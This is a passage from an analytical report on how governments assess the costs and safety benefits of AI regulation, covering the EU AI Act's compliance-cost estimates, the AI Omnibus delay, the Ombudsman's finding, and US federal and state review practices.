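- the others could not give a figure.

The Commission reports an average increase of 34%. One way to get exactly that number is to use 80%, 65% and 35% for the three groups and count everyone else as expecting no increase. If the Commission had averaged only the companies that gave a figure, the increase would have been about 57% and the saving €113–340 million. The percentages could also have come from just 15 or 30 respondents, so a few companies could have changed the result by tens of millions of euros.

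The calculation for registration is much simpler. The Commission started from the 222,750 companies that use AI and assumed that a third also develop it, 10% of those have potentially high-risk systems, and 20% of those could claim the exemption. That leaves 1,485 companies, each spending two and a half hours at €40 an hour. The saving is about 0.05% of the AI total. The Jacques Delors Centre objects that ending registration could make enforcement more expensive and leave the public less informed, and that the Commission considered neither effect. Parliament and the Council seem to have agreed, because they kept the duty and called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

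### The AI Omnibus: the harm from delay

The European Commission does not quantify the harm that delaying the high-risk rules might allow, and its descriptions of the effects are inconsistent. It accepts that the delay could "slightly" postpone the AI Act's benefits for society at large. It also accepts that benefits for fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, could arrive later, but argues that applying the rules without standards might be unworkable or extremely costly and would restrict companies' freedom to do business. It concludes that the delay "appears proportionate". In the proposal itself, however, the Commission says it does not expect the amendments to change the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights.

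The European Commission expects no change in safety because the amendments affect neither which systems the law covers nor what those systems must do. That reasoning omits the delay in the rules, which start 16 months later than planned for listed uses, such as hiring, and a year later for products. If the rules prevent any injuries, the delay allows some of those injuries to happen.

The best argument for the Commission's view is that the rules would have prevented very little in those months, because companies without standards would not have known exactly what to do and many countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce them. That may be true, but it is a forecast of the rules' effectiveness, and the Commission would have needed evidence for it. The 2021 assessment gave no figures for benefits, so it could not supply that evidence.

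The Commission could have done a break-even calculation instead. By its figures, the delay saves €68–204 million a year, so it is worthwhile if starting the rules on time, without standards, would have prevented less harm than that. If each incident caused €1 million of harm, the rules would have to prevent between 68 and 204 incidents a year across the EU to break even. Officials could then have asked whether the high-risk systems in use were likely to cause that many preventable incidents. The true break-even point would be somewhat higher, because the delay also postpones companies' ordinary compliance costs, which the Commission did not count.

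### The Commission's defence and its critics

The Commission defends the delay mostly on grounds of feasibility. In one consultation, 77.5% of the companies developing AI named the timetable for the high-risk rules as their main difficulty. Some consumer groups, standards bodies and citizens argued instead that a slowdown would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Commission also points out that it did publish an analysis, based partly on the 2021 assessment, so that Parliament and the Council could debate the proposal with evidence.

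The Jacques Delors Centre replies that the analysis counts savings without costs. It argues that companies that prepared early for August 2026 may have to pay twice, and that governments can't offer meaningful AI training for free. Under the Commission's own manual, officials should assess benefits and indirect costs whenever they estimate cost savings, so that the savings don't undermine what a rule achieves. The Centre doesn't estimate the missing costs either, so it hasn't shown that the Omnibus does more harm than good. But the Commission made the proposal, so it should have assessed them under its manual.

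Parliament and the Council then added provisions that the Commission's analysis did not cover. They banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider did not intend this use and has adequate safeguards against it. They called the harm severe but did not estimate how much of it the ban would prevent.

They also moved AI in machinery from the AI Act's main regime to the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must now amend to provide a consistent level of protection.

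Finally, the legislators rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. It no longer includes systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience. The legislators present this as a clarification. The European Commission had planned to address the question in guidelines. It concluded that safety would not change because it assumed the law would keep covering the same systems. If the new definition excludes systems that the old one included, that conclusion no longer holds.

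### The Ombudsman's finding on urgent proposals

On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, the Ombudsman signed a finding of maladministration in the way the Commission prepares simplification laws. Critics of the AI Omnibus often mention this finding, but it covers three other initiatives, none of them about AI: a package on companies' sustainability duties known as Omnibus I, changes to farm policy, and laws against migrant smuggling. All three would normally have required an impact assessment, which the Commission skipped on grounds of urgency.

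The European Ombudsman objected that the Commission had never defined urgency, so that any proposal could count as urgent if the political leadership wanted it to. In the farm and migration cases, the Commission could not produce a written record of the decision to make an exception. For Omnibus I, other departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. The analysis that was supposed to replace an impact assessment of the farm proposal appeared more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after the changes became law.

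One of her criticisms does apply to the AI Omnibus by analogy. The Commission had justified new proposals with assessments made years earlier, and she wrote that in such cases it should explain whether the old results were still valid. The Commission took its estimates of compliance costs for the AI Omnibus from the 2021 assessment, which was made before ChatGPT was released and before the negotiators changed the law.

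The Ombudsman can't annul a law or force the Commission to redo its work. In response to her finding, the Commission promised to record and explain its exceptions, and in April 2026 it listed what it would consider in deciding whether a proposal is urgent: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and "political context". It also required the document that replaces an impact assessment in the most urgent cases to include, among other things, a cost-benefit analysis, and gave itself up to three months after the proposal to publish that document.

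The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the three cases that June without declaring the problem solved. The Ombudsman considers one of the new criteria, "political context", too vague and still sees a risk that urgent law-making will become the norm. The AI Omnibus would have met another of the new criteria, since the original start date of the high-risk rules was a legal deadline that the EU had set for itself.

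### US executive orders and agency rules

In the United States, Executive Order 12866 creates the main duty to assess regulations, which falls on the agencies that write them. An agency has to estimate the costs and benefits of a significant rule, and analyse alternatives in more detail if the rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. (The threshold was $200 million from 2023 until the Trump administration restored the old one in 2025.) A president who signs an executive order has no such duty, even if the order tells agencies to regulate a whole industry.

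Congress's yearly spending laws require the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to publish a statement of each executive order's effect on the federal budget. OMB usually keeps these statements short and often describes the effect as minimal. They cover only the budget, so they don't measure other effects, such as how many injuries an order prevents.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the broadest American attempt to regulate AI by presidential order. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, such as writing guidelines for testing AI models, and set deadlines for many of them. It also directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It contained no forecast of how much it would reduce any harm. During 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed the tasks due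 so far, which shows the work they did rather than its effects.

One part of the order did lead to a draft regulation, and the duty to assess applied to that draft. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters to report every quarter on their plans, their security against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The department expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies, so the cost was far below the threshold for a full analysis. A separate law on government paperwork also required the department to estimate how many hours companies would spend on the reports.

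Neither requirement made the department predict how it would use the information or what harm that would prevent. Because the expected cost was so small, the rule could have taken effect without any estimate of its benefits, even though its purpose was national security. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that might hold back American AI. It included no estimate of what companies would save or what risks might increase. In July 2025 Trump signed three more AI orders, on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in government. In December 2025 he signed an order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he argues that fifty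 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, but he does not say how much the rules cost or what harm they prevent. A repeal needs a forecast as much as a new rule does, because saying that a rule achieves little is also a claim about its effects.

White House memos to agencies are outside Executive Order 12866 too, because they deal with how the government runs itself. In March 2024 the OMB told agencies to test and monitor AI systems that could affect people's safety or rights. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with one that keeps similar duties for "high-impact" AI. Both memos require an "AI impact assessment", which evaluates an AI system rather than a rule. For example, an agency that wants to use AI to decide on benefit claims has to write down the system's expected benefits and risks. The memos contain no forecast of how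 much harm their requirements will prevent across the government, although the agencies' assessments could later help someone measure it.

### Budget scores in Congress

Congress has no duty to assess the effects of the laws it passes. The nearest equivalent is the budget score, an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) of how a bill would change federal spending and revenue, usually over ten years. The CBO prepares one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Under a 1995 law, it must also say whether a bill's requirements would cost companies, or state and local governments, more than a set amount in a year.

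Suppose a bill would create an office of 20 inspectors for AI in hospitals and halve the number of patients harmed by faulty AI diagnoses. The CBO would count the inspectors' salaries and check whether the hospitals' compliance costs exceeded the limit. It would count the avoided harm only as far as it changed the federal budget, for instance by lowering spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. A bill with the same number of inspectors but no benefit to patients would score at most slightly worse.

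### Fiscal notes in the states

State legislatures have a similar document, the fiscal note, which estimates what a bill would cost the state and sometimes local governments. Neither fiscal notes nor budget scores have to include a forecast of the bill's effect on safety.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The committees that handle spending bills look at a law's public cost, which for SB 53 includes the staff who receive incident reports, the lawyers who enforce the law, and the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster the law also provides for. Because a cluster is expensive, the provision that could affect the budget most has little to do with reducing catastrophic risk. A fiscal analysis does not cover the developers'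 compliance costs or the incidents the law might prevent.

California requires a state agency to prepare a detailed assessment of costs and benefits if its regulation would have an economic impact of more than $50 million in a year. The state's privacy agency prepared one for its rules on automated decisions. No one has to prepare this assessment if the legislature puts the same requirements in a statute.

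New York requires fiscal notes mainly for bills that affect local governments or public pensions. Its RAISE Act regulates AI developers, so it is in neither group. Sponsors do attach a memo to their bills with a heading for the effect on public budgets. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after they agreed on changes. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the final version provides for a new office in the state's financial regulator. Starting in 2027, developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

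New York had no safety forecast for the June version. A forecast would have needed revision by December, because fines and oversight affect how many companies comply.

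## How the costs of AI rules are estimated

When governments quantify the effects of an AI rule, they mostly estimate its costs. For example, according to the European Commission's full *Impact Assessment* (2021) of the EU's AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems would cost companies €100–500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million to prove that they had complied. The Commission took the underlying figures from a study it had paid for, and the two documents give enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation.

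### The Standard Cost Model

The Standard Cost Model originated in the Netherlands, and almost all EU governments now use it. It estimates the cost of a duty from the time the duty takes:

cost = hours per case × hourly wage × number of cases

The cost of anything a firm has to buy is added to this. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, applied the model to five planned duties for AI systems. For the duty on training data, the study listed nine activities, such as checking the quality of a dataset and testing the system, and looked up each one in a German government table of standard times for office tasks such as filling in forms and holding meetings. The total was 5,180.5 minutes, or about 86 hours. At €32 an hour, the average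 for the EU's information and communication sector, that makes €2,763.

| Duty | Staff time | Cost of that time | Purchases and extra staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 hours | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | 37 hours | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 hours | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 hours | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
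| Robustness and accuracy | 79 hours | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 hours | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The half-minute in the first total is misleading because nobody timed a company doing this work. But Renda and colleagues asked companies to check the estimates, at a workshop and in a questionnaire. Companies said €32 was too low for AI specialists. The team kept it as an EU average, reasoning that these companies came from richer member states.

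### From €29,277 to €6,000

The Commission counted only the first three duties. It reasoned that any competent company already makes sure its product is robust and accurate, and that human oversight is a cost for the organisation that uses a system, not the one that develops it. The three duties it counted add up to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000. The two it left out make up 63% of the original total.

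It then cut the €10,000 by about a third, to €6,000–7,000, to exclude work that companies would do without the law. The Commission calls this the business-as-usual factor. The size of the cut matches a calculation in the study, where the team ranked industries by how much data they use and assumed that data-heavy industries were better prepared. They also assumed that preparation could save a company at most half of its costs, and that less prepared industries would partly or fully catch up with the IT industry by 2025. These assumptions produced an average saving of 36% in 2025. Neither the 50% limit nor the speed of catching up comes from a measurement.

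The Commission may also have subtracted the same work twice. In the study, the 36% applies to all five duties and comes to about €10,650 per system. That is almost the same as the cost of the robustness duty, which the Commission had already removed because companies do that work anyway. If most of the work companies already do was in robustness, there was little left to subtract from the three remaining duties, and the cost per system should have stayed near €10,780.

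### From one system to the whole EU

To estimate a total, the Commission first divided the cost per system by the study's figure for developing a system, €170,000, and put the result at roughly 4–5%. (The exact result is 3.5–4.1%.) It multiplied this share by the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion, and got about €3 billion, the cost if every AI system were high-risk. The Commission expected that only 5–15% would be, which gives €150–450 million, or €100–500 million after generous rounding. Without rounding at any step, the result is €115–401 million, so the rounding made little difference.

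The inputs to the estimate are less reliable than the calculations. The €170,000 is the middle of a price range that Renda and colleagues found in online guides from three commercial firms. They also cite an estimate as low as €5,000. For investment, the team took global forecasts from two market research companies and multiplied them by 22%, Europe's share of the AI software market. These forecasts measure what customers spend on AI, which the team treated as the cost of developing it by assuming that developers only break even.

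Renda and colleagues consider the exact price of a system unimportant because they asked experts to estimate the compliance cost as a percentage. Their model treats a €340,000 system as two €170,000 units and assumes it needs twice the compliance work. That may be reasonable for large systems, but it fails for small ones. A developer has to write instructions and describe the training data whether a system costs €20,000 or €200,000. If the compliance cost stayed at €7,000, it would be 35% of the price of the €20,000 system.

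### Which assumptions matter most

The table below starts from the middle of the Commission's ranges and changes one assumption at a time. The starting values are a 4.5% cost share (€7,650 for a €170,000 system), €65 billion of investment and a 10% high-risk share.

| Assumption changed | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | €293 million |
| 5% of systems are high-risk | €146 million |
| 15% are high-risk | €439 million |
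| 25% are high-risk | €731 million |
| Investment is €30 billion, the Commission's lower figure | €135 million |
| The average system costs €85,000, with the same compliance work | €585 million |
| The average system costs €250,000, with the same compliance work | €199 million |
| No reduction for business as usual (6.3% cost share) | €412 million |
| All five duties count, with no reduction (17.2%) | €1.12 billion |

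The estimates of hours are the most detailed part of the work, but they have little effect on the total. If the team's estimate of the hours for the data duty were off by half, the cost of the three duties would change by 13%. Whether the team counts three duties or five affects the total far more, and so does the share of systems that are high-risk.

The Commission had no count of high-risk systems, since legislators had not yet settled the list. It chose a share of 5–15% because it expected the category to cover exceptional cases. Renda and colleagues assumed 10%, and noted that the true share would depend on the legal definition and on how companies reacted to it.

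### Later estimates of the high-risk share

Two later estimates are higher, but neither measures quite the same thing. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified a sample of companies' AI systems under the drafts the EU was then negotiating. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample was therefore between 18% and 58%.

The second estimate covers German start-ups under the final law. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), funded by Bavaria's digital ministry, examines 2,451 uses of AI collected from the websites of 628 start-ups. A language model classified the uses, and lawyers reviewed the results. Of the 559 start-ups they could classify, 142, or 25.4%, had at least one high-risk use. The institute concludes that the Commission's 5–15% estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups.

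The data do not fully support that conclusion, because the Commission estimated a share of applications and the institute counted companies. The start-ups had about four uses each. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, about 6.5% of all uses would be high-risk, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The researchers also did not apply the exemptions for systems that, for example, only do preparatory work, so some of the 142 may not be high-risk. The most useful number for a cost estimate would be the high-risk share of spending, because medical and biometric systems may well cost more than the average chatbot.

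The Commission's figures are hard to reconcile with each other. At €170,000 per system, €65 billion pays for about 382,000 systems. If 5–15% of them are high-risk, that makes 19,000 to 57,000 new high-risk systems a year. But the Commission's assumptions in its 2025 analysis of the AI Omnibus imply that only about 7,400 companies have potentially high-risk systems. Each would have to develop roughly three to eight such systems a year, although in 2021 the Commission expected most small firms to produce one or two AI applications of any kind a year. Part of the gap may come from counting one expensive system as several units.

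The definition of a high-risk AI system is also not settled. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), the Commission was taking comments until 23 June 2026 on draft guidelines for classifying systems. The final wording could change the total cost more than any correction to the hours.

### The €31 billion forecast

Three months after the Commission published its proposal, the Center for Data Innovation produced a forecast many times higher. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

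The €31 billion figure comes from the same study the Commission used. All five duties together cost €29,277, which is 17.2% of €170,000. Applying that percentage to the study's higher forecast of all EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025 gives €31.3 billion.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a response from the team that produced the study, argues that Mueller wrongly applied the cost to every AI system, although the main duties cover only high-risk ones, and ignored the work that companies would do anyway. If 10% of systems are high-risk, the study's tables reduce the €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion, and then to €2.4 billion after subtracting business-as-usual work. Adding the study's estimate of certification costs raises the total to €4.4 billion, about a seventh of Mueller's figure.

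Mueller replied that 10% was arbitrary. He calculated that the sectors in which the Act lists high-risk uses make up about 35% of the European economy, and he expected regulators to extend the list. CEPS answered that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not a timetable planner. CEPS is right about this, and even Mueller's own figure of 35% would reduce his total from €31 billion to €11 billion.

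Mueller's argument about business as usual was stronger. A Commission official had told Tech Monitor that normal companies need to make their systems robust and accurate anyway to sell them. Mueller asked why, in that case, the law was necessary. The official answered that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

Work that a company would have done without the rule is neither a cost nor a benefit of the rule. The Commission assumed that normal companies already meet the robustness duty, which implies that the duty would make little difference to their products. The duty could still prevent a lot of harm if a careless minority causes most of it. But then the Commission should have estimated the size of that minority and added €10,733 to the cost for each of the minority's systems.

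The Commission's total is also much lower than the one in the study it commissioned. For 2025, Renda and colleagues forecast €726 million for compliance and €727 million for certification, a total of about €1.5 billion, compared with the Commission's €200–600 million. Part of the difference is justified, because the study assumed that an outside body would examine every high-risk system, at a cost of up to €23,000, whereas the Commission's proposal let most developers check their own. The rest comes mainly from the duties the Commission left out. For this reason, Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warn against treating the assessment and the study as one source, and think that the Center for Data Innovation missed the difference.

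### Quality-management systems

The Act requires developers of high-risk AI to have a quality-management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and updating products. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explain that they left out the cost of this system because most of the companies already have one, so including the cost would be "misleading". Mueller said a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

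Mueller's figure goes back to an expert at Philips, who told the study team what a medical device company with 100 employees would pay. Setting up a system from scratch and getting one product assessed would cost €193,000–330,050, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The study adds these to give a first-year total of €264,400–401,450, although CEPS objected that Mueller had probably just added the two upper figures together. The better objection is that Mueller applied his figure to businesses with up to 50 employees, while the study estimates €216,000–319,000 for a firm of 50.

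The Commission's side also exaggerated when the official who spoke to Tech Monitor said that companies with a quality-management system would have no additional costs. For such companies, Renda and colleagues estimated one-off costs of €117,750–174,800, including an upgrade, audits, an information security system and the paperwork for one product.

How much this adds to the total depends on how many developers lack a system. A maker of medical devices will have one, but a start-up that sells software for sorting job applications has probably never needed one, because product safety law did not apply to it. If 1,000 such start-ups had to set one up, they would spend €193–330 million, about as much as the Commission's yearly estimate for the whole EU. The Commission would have needed a count of these firms to justify leaving the cost out.

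### Other costs the method leaves out

The Commission calls its figures a theoretical maximum, because they assume that each company starts with nothing in place. They are not a maximum in the ordinary sense, because they also omit several real expenses:

- **Legal advice.** Companies told the study team that they would need lawyers for every duty, at €250–1,600 an hour. Twenty hours would cost between €5,000 and €32,000, compared with €10,000 for the three duties together. Renda and colleagues left this out because they could not estimate the hours.
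- **Human oversight.** The Commission estimates that an organisation using a high-risk system would spend €5,000–8,000 a year on supervising it where the use requires this, but does not include the money in its total. If the 38,000 high-risk systems in the 10% case had one user each, the study's figure of €7,764 would add almost €300 million a year. Many systems will have more than one user.
- **Starting up.** Renda and colleagues describe the one-off costs for the whole economy as almost futile to estimate while the standards do not exist.
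- **Delay.** A company that waits for a certificate loses sales in the meantime, and the study does not put a price on that.

These omissions also affect the Commission's comparison with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Commission notes that 40% of small and medium-sized firms spent more than €10,000 in their first year under that law. Those firms reported what they had actually paid, presumably including lawyers and set-up work. The AI figure excludes both and is a cost per system rather than per firm.

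### Market effects and trust

The Standard Cost Model assumes that companies build the same products as before and pay extra for each one. In practice, some will raise prices and others will leave the market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the prices of high-risk systems could rise by the Commission's 6–10% if developers pass on both compliance and verification costs. Some small companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated products. This would lower the measured cost of compliance, because products that are never built don't need to be certified. If half of the developers gave up, the Commission's estimate would look too high, although Europe would have lost half of its high-risk systems.

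Mueller's prediction that investment will fall by almost 20% is too large for a cost that applies to only some systems. If 10% of systems are high-risk and each costs 17% more, the average cost of AI development rises by 1.7%. Investors would have to react very strongly to that increase to cut their total spending by a fifth.

The Commission also argues that legal requirements for high-risk systems will make buyers trust them more and therefore buy more, but it does not estimate how much more. Mueller replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI companies.

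In 2023 the UK government commissioned an analysis of its options for AI regulation that tried to model market effects and trust as well as compliance. This is closer to what a decision-maker needs, since a rule that costs €300 million may also bring in €400 million of extra profit. But the result then depends on how much trust raises sales, which is even harder to find out than the share of systems that are high-risk. Suppose that developers sell €6.5 billion of high-risk systems a year, make a 20% profit on extra sales, and pay €293 million to comply. Trust would have to raise their sales by about 22% to cover the cost, so an analyst who assumed a 30% rise would find a net gain, while a 10% rise would give a net loss. Surveys in which people say they would trust regulated AI more don't measure how much more of it they would buy.

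The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. The Commission calculated costs assuming that member states would not pass their own AI laws. In the same passage, it cites an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national laws. That benefit and the €100–500 million cost are therefore measured against different baselines. If national laws were likely, part of the compliance cost would have arisen anyway and the EU rule costs less than estimated, whereas if they were unlikely, most of the €294.9 billion would not be a gain from the EU rule.

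### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer figures reuse the 2021 study or do not measure costs directly. In November 2025, the Commission reused its earlier estimate of €100–500 million to calculate what the AI Omnibus would save.

The highest recent total comes from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, which puts the yearly cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is between five and sixteen times the Commission's estimate for high-risk systems, which includes verification, and close to the €3 billion the Commission calculated for a law covering every AI system. The association's members pay these costs and want fewer rules, so no one can rely on its figure without a published calculation.

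The appliedAI Institute, which is funded by Bavaria, cites the study's cost estimate of €216,000–319,000 for a firm of 50 employees and did not collect new cost data. It also found that high-risk start-ups had raised more money on average (€7.2 million) than low-risk ones (€5.7 million). This is little evidence about whether the Act discourages investors, because the funding data date from July 2024, just before the Act came into force.

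ITIF returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), which argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of the general-purpose models and many of the high-risk systems used in Europe. The argument is plausible, but it concerns who pays, not how much. Much of it is about fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. For Microsoft, with revenue of $281.7 billion in 2025, that would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year that Nagrath gives for its AI business. Fines are not compliance costs, since a company that follows the law pays none, but the risk of a fine may still persuade a company to spend more on lawyers or keep a product out of Europe.

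The EU institutions published no estimate of what the rules would cost for general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the nonprofit The Future Society, compared the cost of the proposed duties with the total investment needed to build a model. That relative cost depends on the model, since even a large team of testers costs little compared with the computing power for a frontier model but could be a serious expense for a company that trains a small one.

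### Can anyone score the 2021 forecast?

The Commission's cost forecast has four of the five parts of a checkable forecast and lacks only a method of measurement. The larger problem is that the forecast was for 2025, before any of the high-risk duties applied. Renda and colleagues had assumed that the law would apply from 2022. The first high-risk duties were instead scheduled for August 2026, and the AI Omnibus then delayed them all, the last until August 2028. Companies have spent money preparing, but none has yet had to comply with these duties.

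The high-risk duties did not apply at any point in the five years Mueller's forecast covered, so the cost he predicted for that period cannot have occurred. The Commission's figure for 2025 was wrong for the same reason.

A fair test would move both forecasts to the first full year in which all the duties apply, which is 2029 on the current timetable. It would be better to check the estimate of 4–5% of development cost than the total in euros, because the percentage doesn't depend on the size of the market or the number of high-risk systems. The AI market has changed since 2021 in ways the market researchers could not have known, and a large error in the investment figure could hide whether the estimated cost per system was accurate.

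Even that percentage may now be out of date. Many start-ups build on a general-purpose model instead of training their own, so a system can cost much less than €170,000 to develop, and a fixed amount of paperwork takes a larger share of the budget. Language models can also draft much of that paperwork, which reduces the hours. An evaluator should therefore record hours, purchases and development costs separately. If the percentage turns out to be 12%, the evaluator could then tell whether compliance took more work than the Commission expected or systems had become cheaper to develop.

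## What the assessments say about safety

The European Commission estimated the cost of the AI Act in euros, but it described the Act's main benefit, fewer injuries and violations of people's rights, only in words. Later assessments of an EU directive on liability, a British plan for regulating AI and a set of Californian privacy rules contain more numbers, but hardly any of those numbers measure safety.

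### How the Commission ranked its options

The European Commission expects the broader options for the AI Act to do more for safety, mainly because they cover more systems. For instance, changes to product laws would cover the AI inside machines, while a general law on high-risk AI would also cover software that manages critical utilities.

This argument concerns only the coverage term in the formula for prevented harm. The Commission does not estimate how much harm AI would cause without the law, how many companies would comply, or how well the requirements would work. It describes the safety problem through examples, such as a medical imaging system that misdiagnoses patients who are poorly represented in its training data. It also cites a consultation in which 83% of respondents rated the danger to safety as an important or very important concern, but the level of concern may not match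 the number of injuries.

The Commission then graded each option against the baseline. The table shows its judgments on whether AI would be safe and respect rights, next to its estimates of what companies would spend.

| Option | Safety and rights, compared with the baseline | Compliance and verification cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | No better | €0–3 billion |
| Separate rules for some sectors | Partly better | No estimate |
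| Rules for high-risk AI | Better | €200–600 million |
| Rules for high-risk AI, voluntary codes for the rest | Better | €200–600 million, plus voluntary spending |
| Rules for all AI | Much better | €4–6 billion |

Rules for all AI received the best grade, but the Commission rejected them as too expensive for what they would add. It weighed the extra cost against extra trust and left out extra safety. Its reason was that most of the additional systems "do not rely on trust". It also called the additional benefits small or non-existent, although it had earlier predicted larger safety benefits from this option than from rules for high-risk AI alone.

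Covering all AI would have cost at least €3.4 billion more a year. If the average incident did €1 million of harm, the broader law would have had to prevent 3,400 more incidents a year to justify the extra cost. The Commission may well be right that low-risk AI does not cause that many, but its grades can't be used to check this, because the difference between "better" and "much better" could be ten injuries or ten thousand.

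The Commission explains more clearly how the law would protect rights. It expects requirements on training data to reduce unintended discrimination, for example by recruitment software. It accepts that some recruitment software might be profitable only if the developer didn't have to stop it from discriminating against women, and that the law could keep such software off the market. But it does not estimate how many applicants this would help.

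The Commission also argues that independent assessors would protect rights better than companies checking their own systems. Yet its preferred option lets developers of recruitment software check their own systems, and requires outside assessment mainly for AI in certain products and for systems that identify people remotely in public places. The Commission estimated that an outside review of one system's documents would cost €3,000–7,500. To judge whether that saving was sensible, lawmakers would also have needed an estimate of the violations that self-checks miss.

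### "Not quantifiable"

Commission officials send the Regulatory Scrutiny Board a summary of costs and benefits with each draft. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) includes the summary for the AI Act, with four benefits:

| Benefit | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
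| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

The officials explain that "not directly quantifiable" means that the amount could be calculated in theory, with much more data or many assumptions. They use "not quantifiable" for amounts that are impossible to calculate, such as the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights.

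That example does not justify the whole first row, which combines rights with physical safety. Governments have put money values on injuries for decades, as NHTSA did for its braking rule. Even for rights, the example concerns only the price, and someone can estimate how many women a biased hiring system rejects without putting a price on a woman's right to fair treatment. The European Commission makes a weaker claim in the assessment itself, that the size of the risks to fundamental rights is "difficult to quantify".

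### Success and its indicators

The AI Act's assessment ends with a chapter on monitoring. The European Commission describes success there partly as European AI that causes no violations of people's rights and no physical harm. It then lists indicators that it would track:

- **Safety and rights:** serious incidents and breaches of rights, twice a year.
- **Investment and innovation:** AI investment and the share of companies using AI, among others.
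- **Enforcement:** recalls and withdrawals of AI systems.
- **The single market:** the level of trust in AI, and the number of national laws that would split the market.

For its safety indicator, the Commission wanted national authorities to report incidents by field of use, both as a total and as a share of the systems in use. The share is useful because the number of AI systems is growing, so total incidents could rise even if individual systems become safer.

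But the Commission gives no starting value or target for any indicator. For uptake, it could at least use a survey it carried out in spring 2020. It had no such survey for harm, and companies would start reporting incidents under the Act only once the Act applied, so an evaluator would have no incident reports from before the law to compare with later ones.

The indicator for enforcement could even get worse as enforcement improves. The Commission treats a rise in recalls as a bad sign, so a country with no inspectors would have a perfect score, while an authority that starts looking for dangerous systems will probably order more recalls at first.

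### The five-part test applied to the AI Act

The Commission's main claims about safety, rights and trust do poorly on the five-part test:

| Claim | Named outcome | Baseline | Size | Date | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of death and injury | Yes | In words | None | None | Incident reports, none from before the Act |
| Violations by high-risk systems "much less likely" | Broad | In words | None | None | Incident reports, none from before the Act |
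| No violations or physical harm from European AI | Yes | None | Zero | None | Incident reports |
| More trust, and therefore more uptake | Yes | 2020 survey, no projection | None | None | Regular surveys |

The only safety claim in the assessments that gives an amount is that European AI will do no harm, and a single injured worker would disprove it. The Commission presumably meant it as an aspiration. It is also a conditional forecast, since it predicts how much harm will occur under the regulation without estimating how much the regulation will prevent.

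The claim that more trust will raise demand for AI comes closest to being checkable, because regular surveys can measure both. But surveys can't separate the law's effect from other changes since 2020, especially the arrival of chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. An evaluator would need a prediction of uptake without the law, and the Commission didn't make one.

The Commission cites a McKinsey forecast that by 2030, companies that adopt AI quickly could gain about 122% in economic value, while slow adopters could lose around 23% of their cash flow. The forecast doesn't estimate how much regulation changes a company's decision to adopt AI.

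### What the Board asked for

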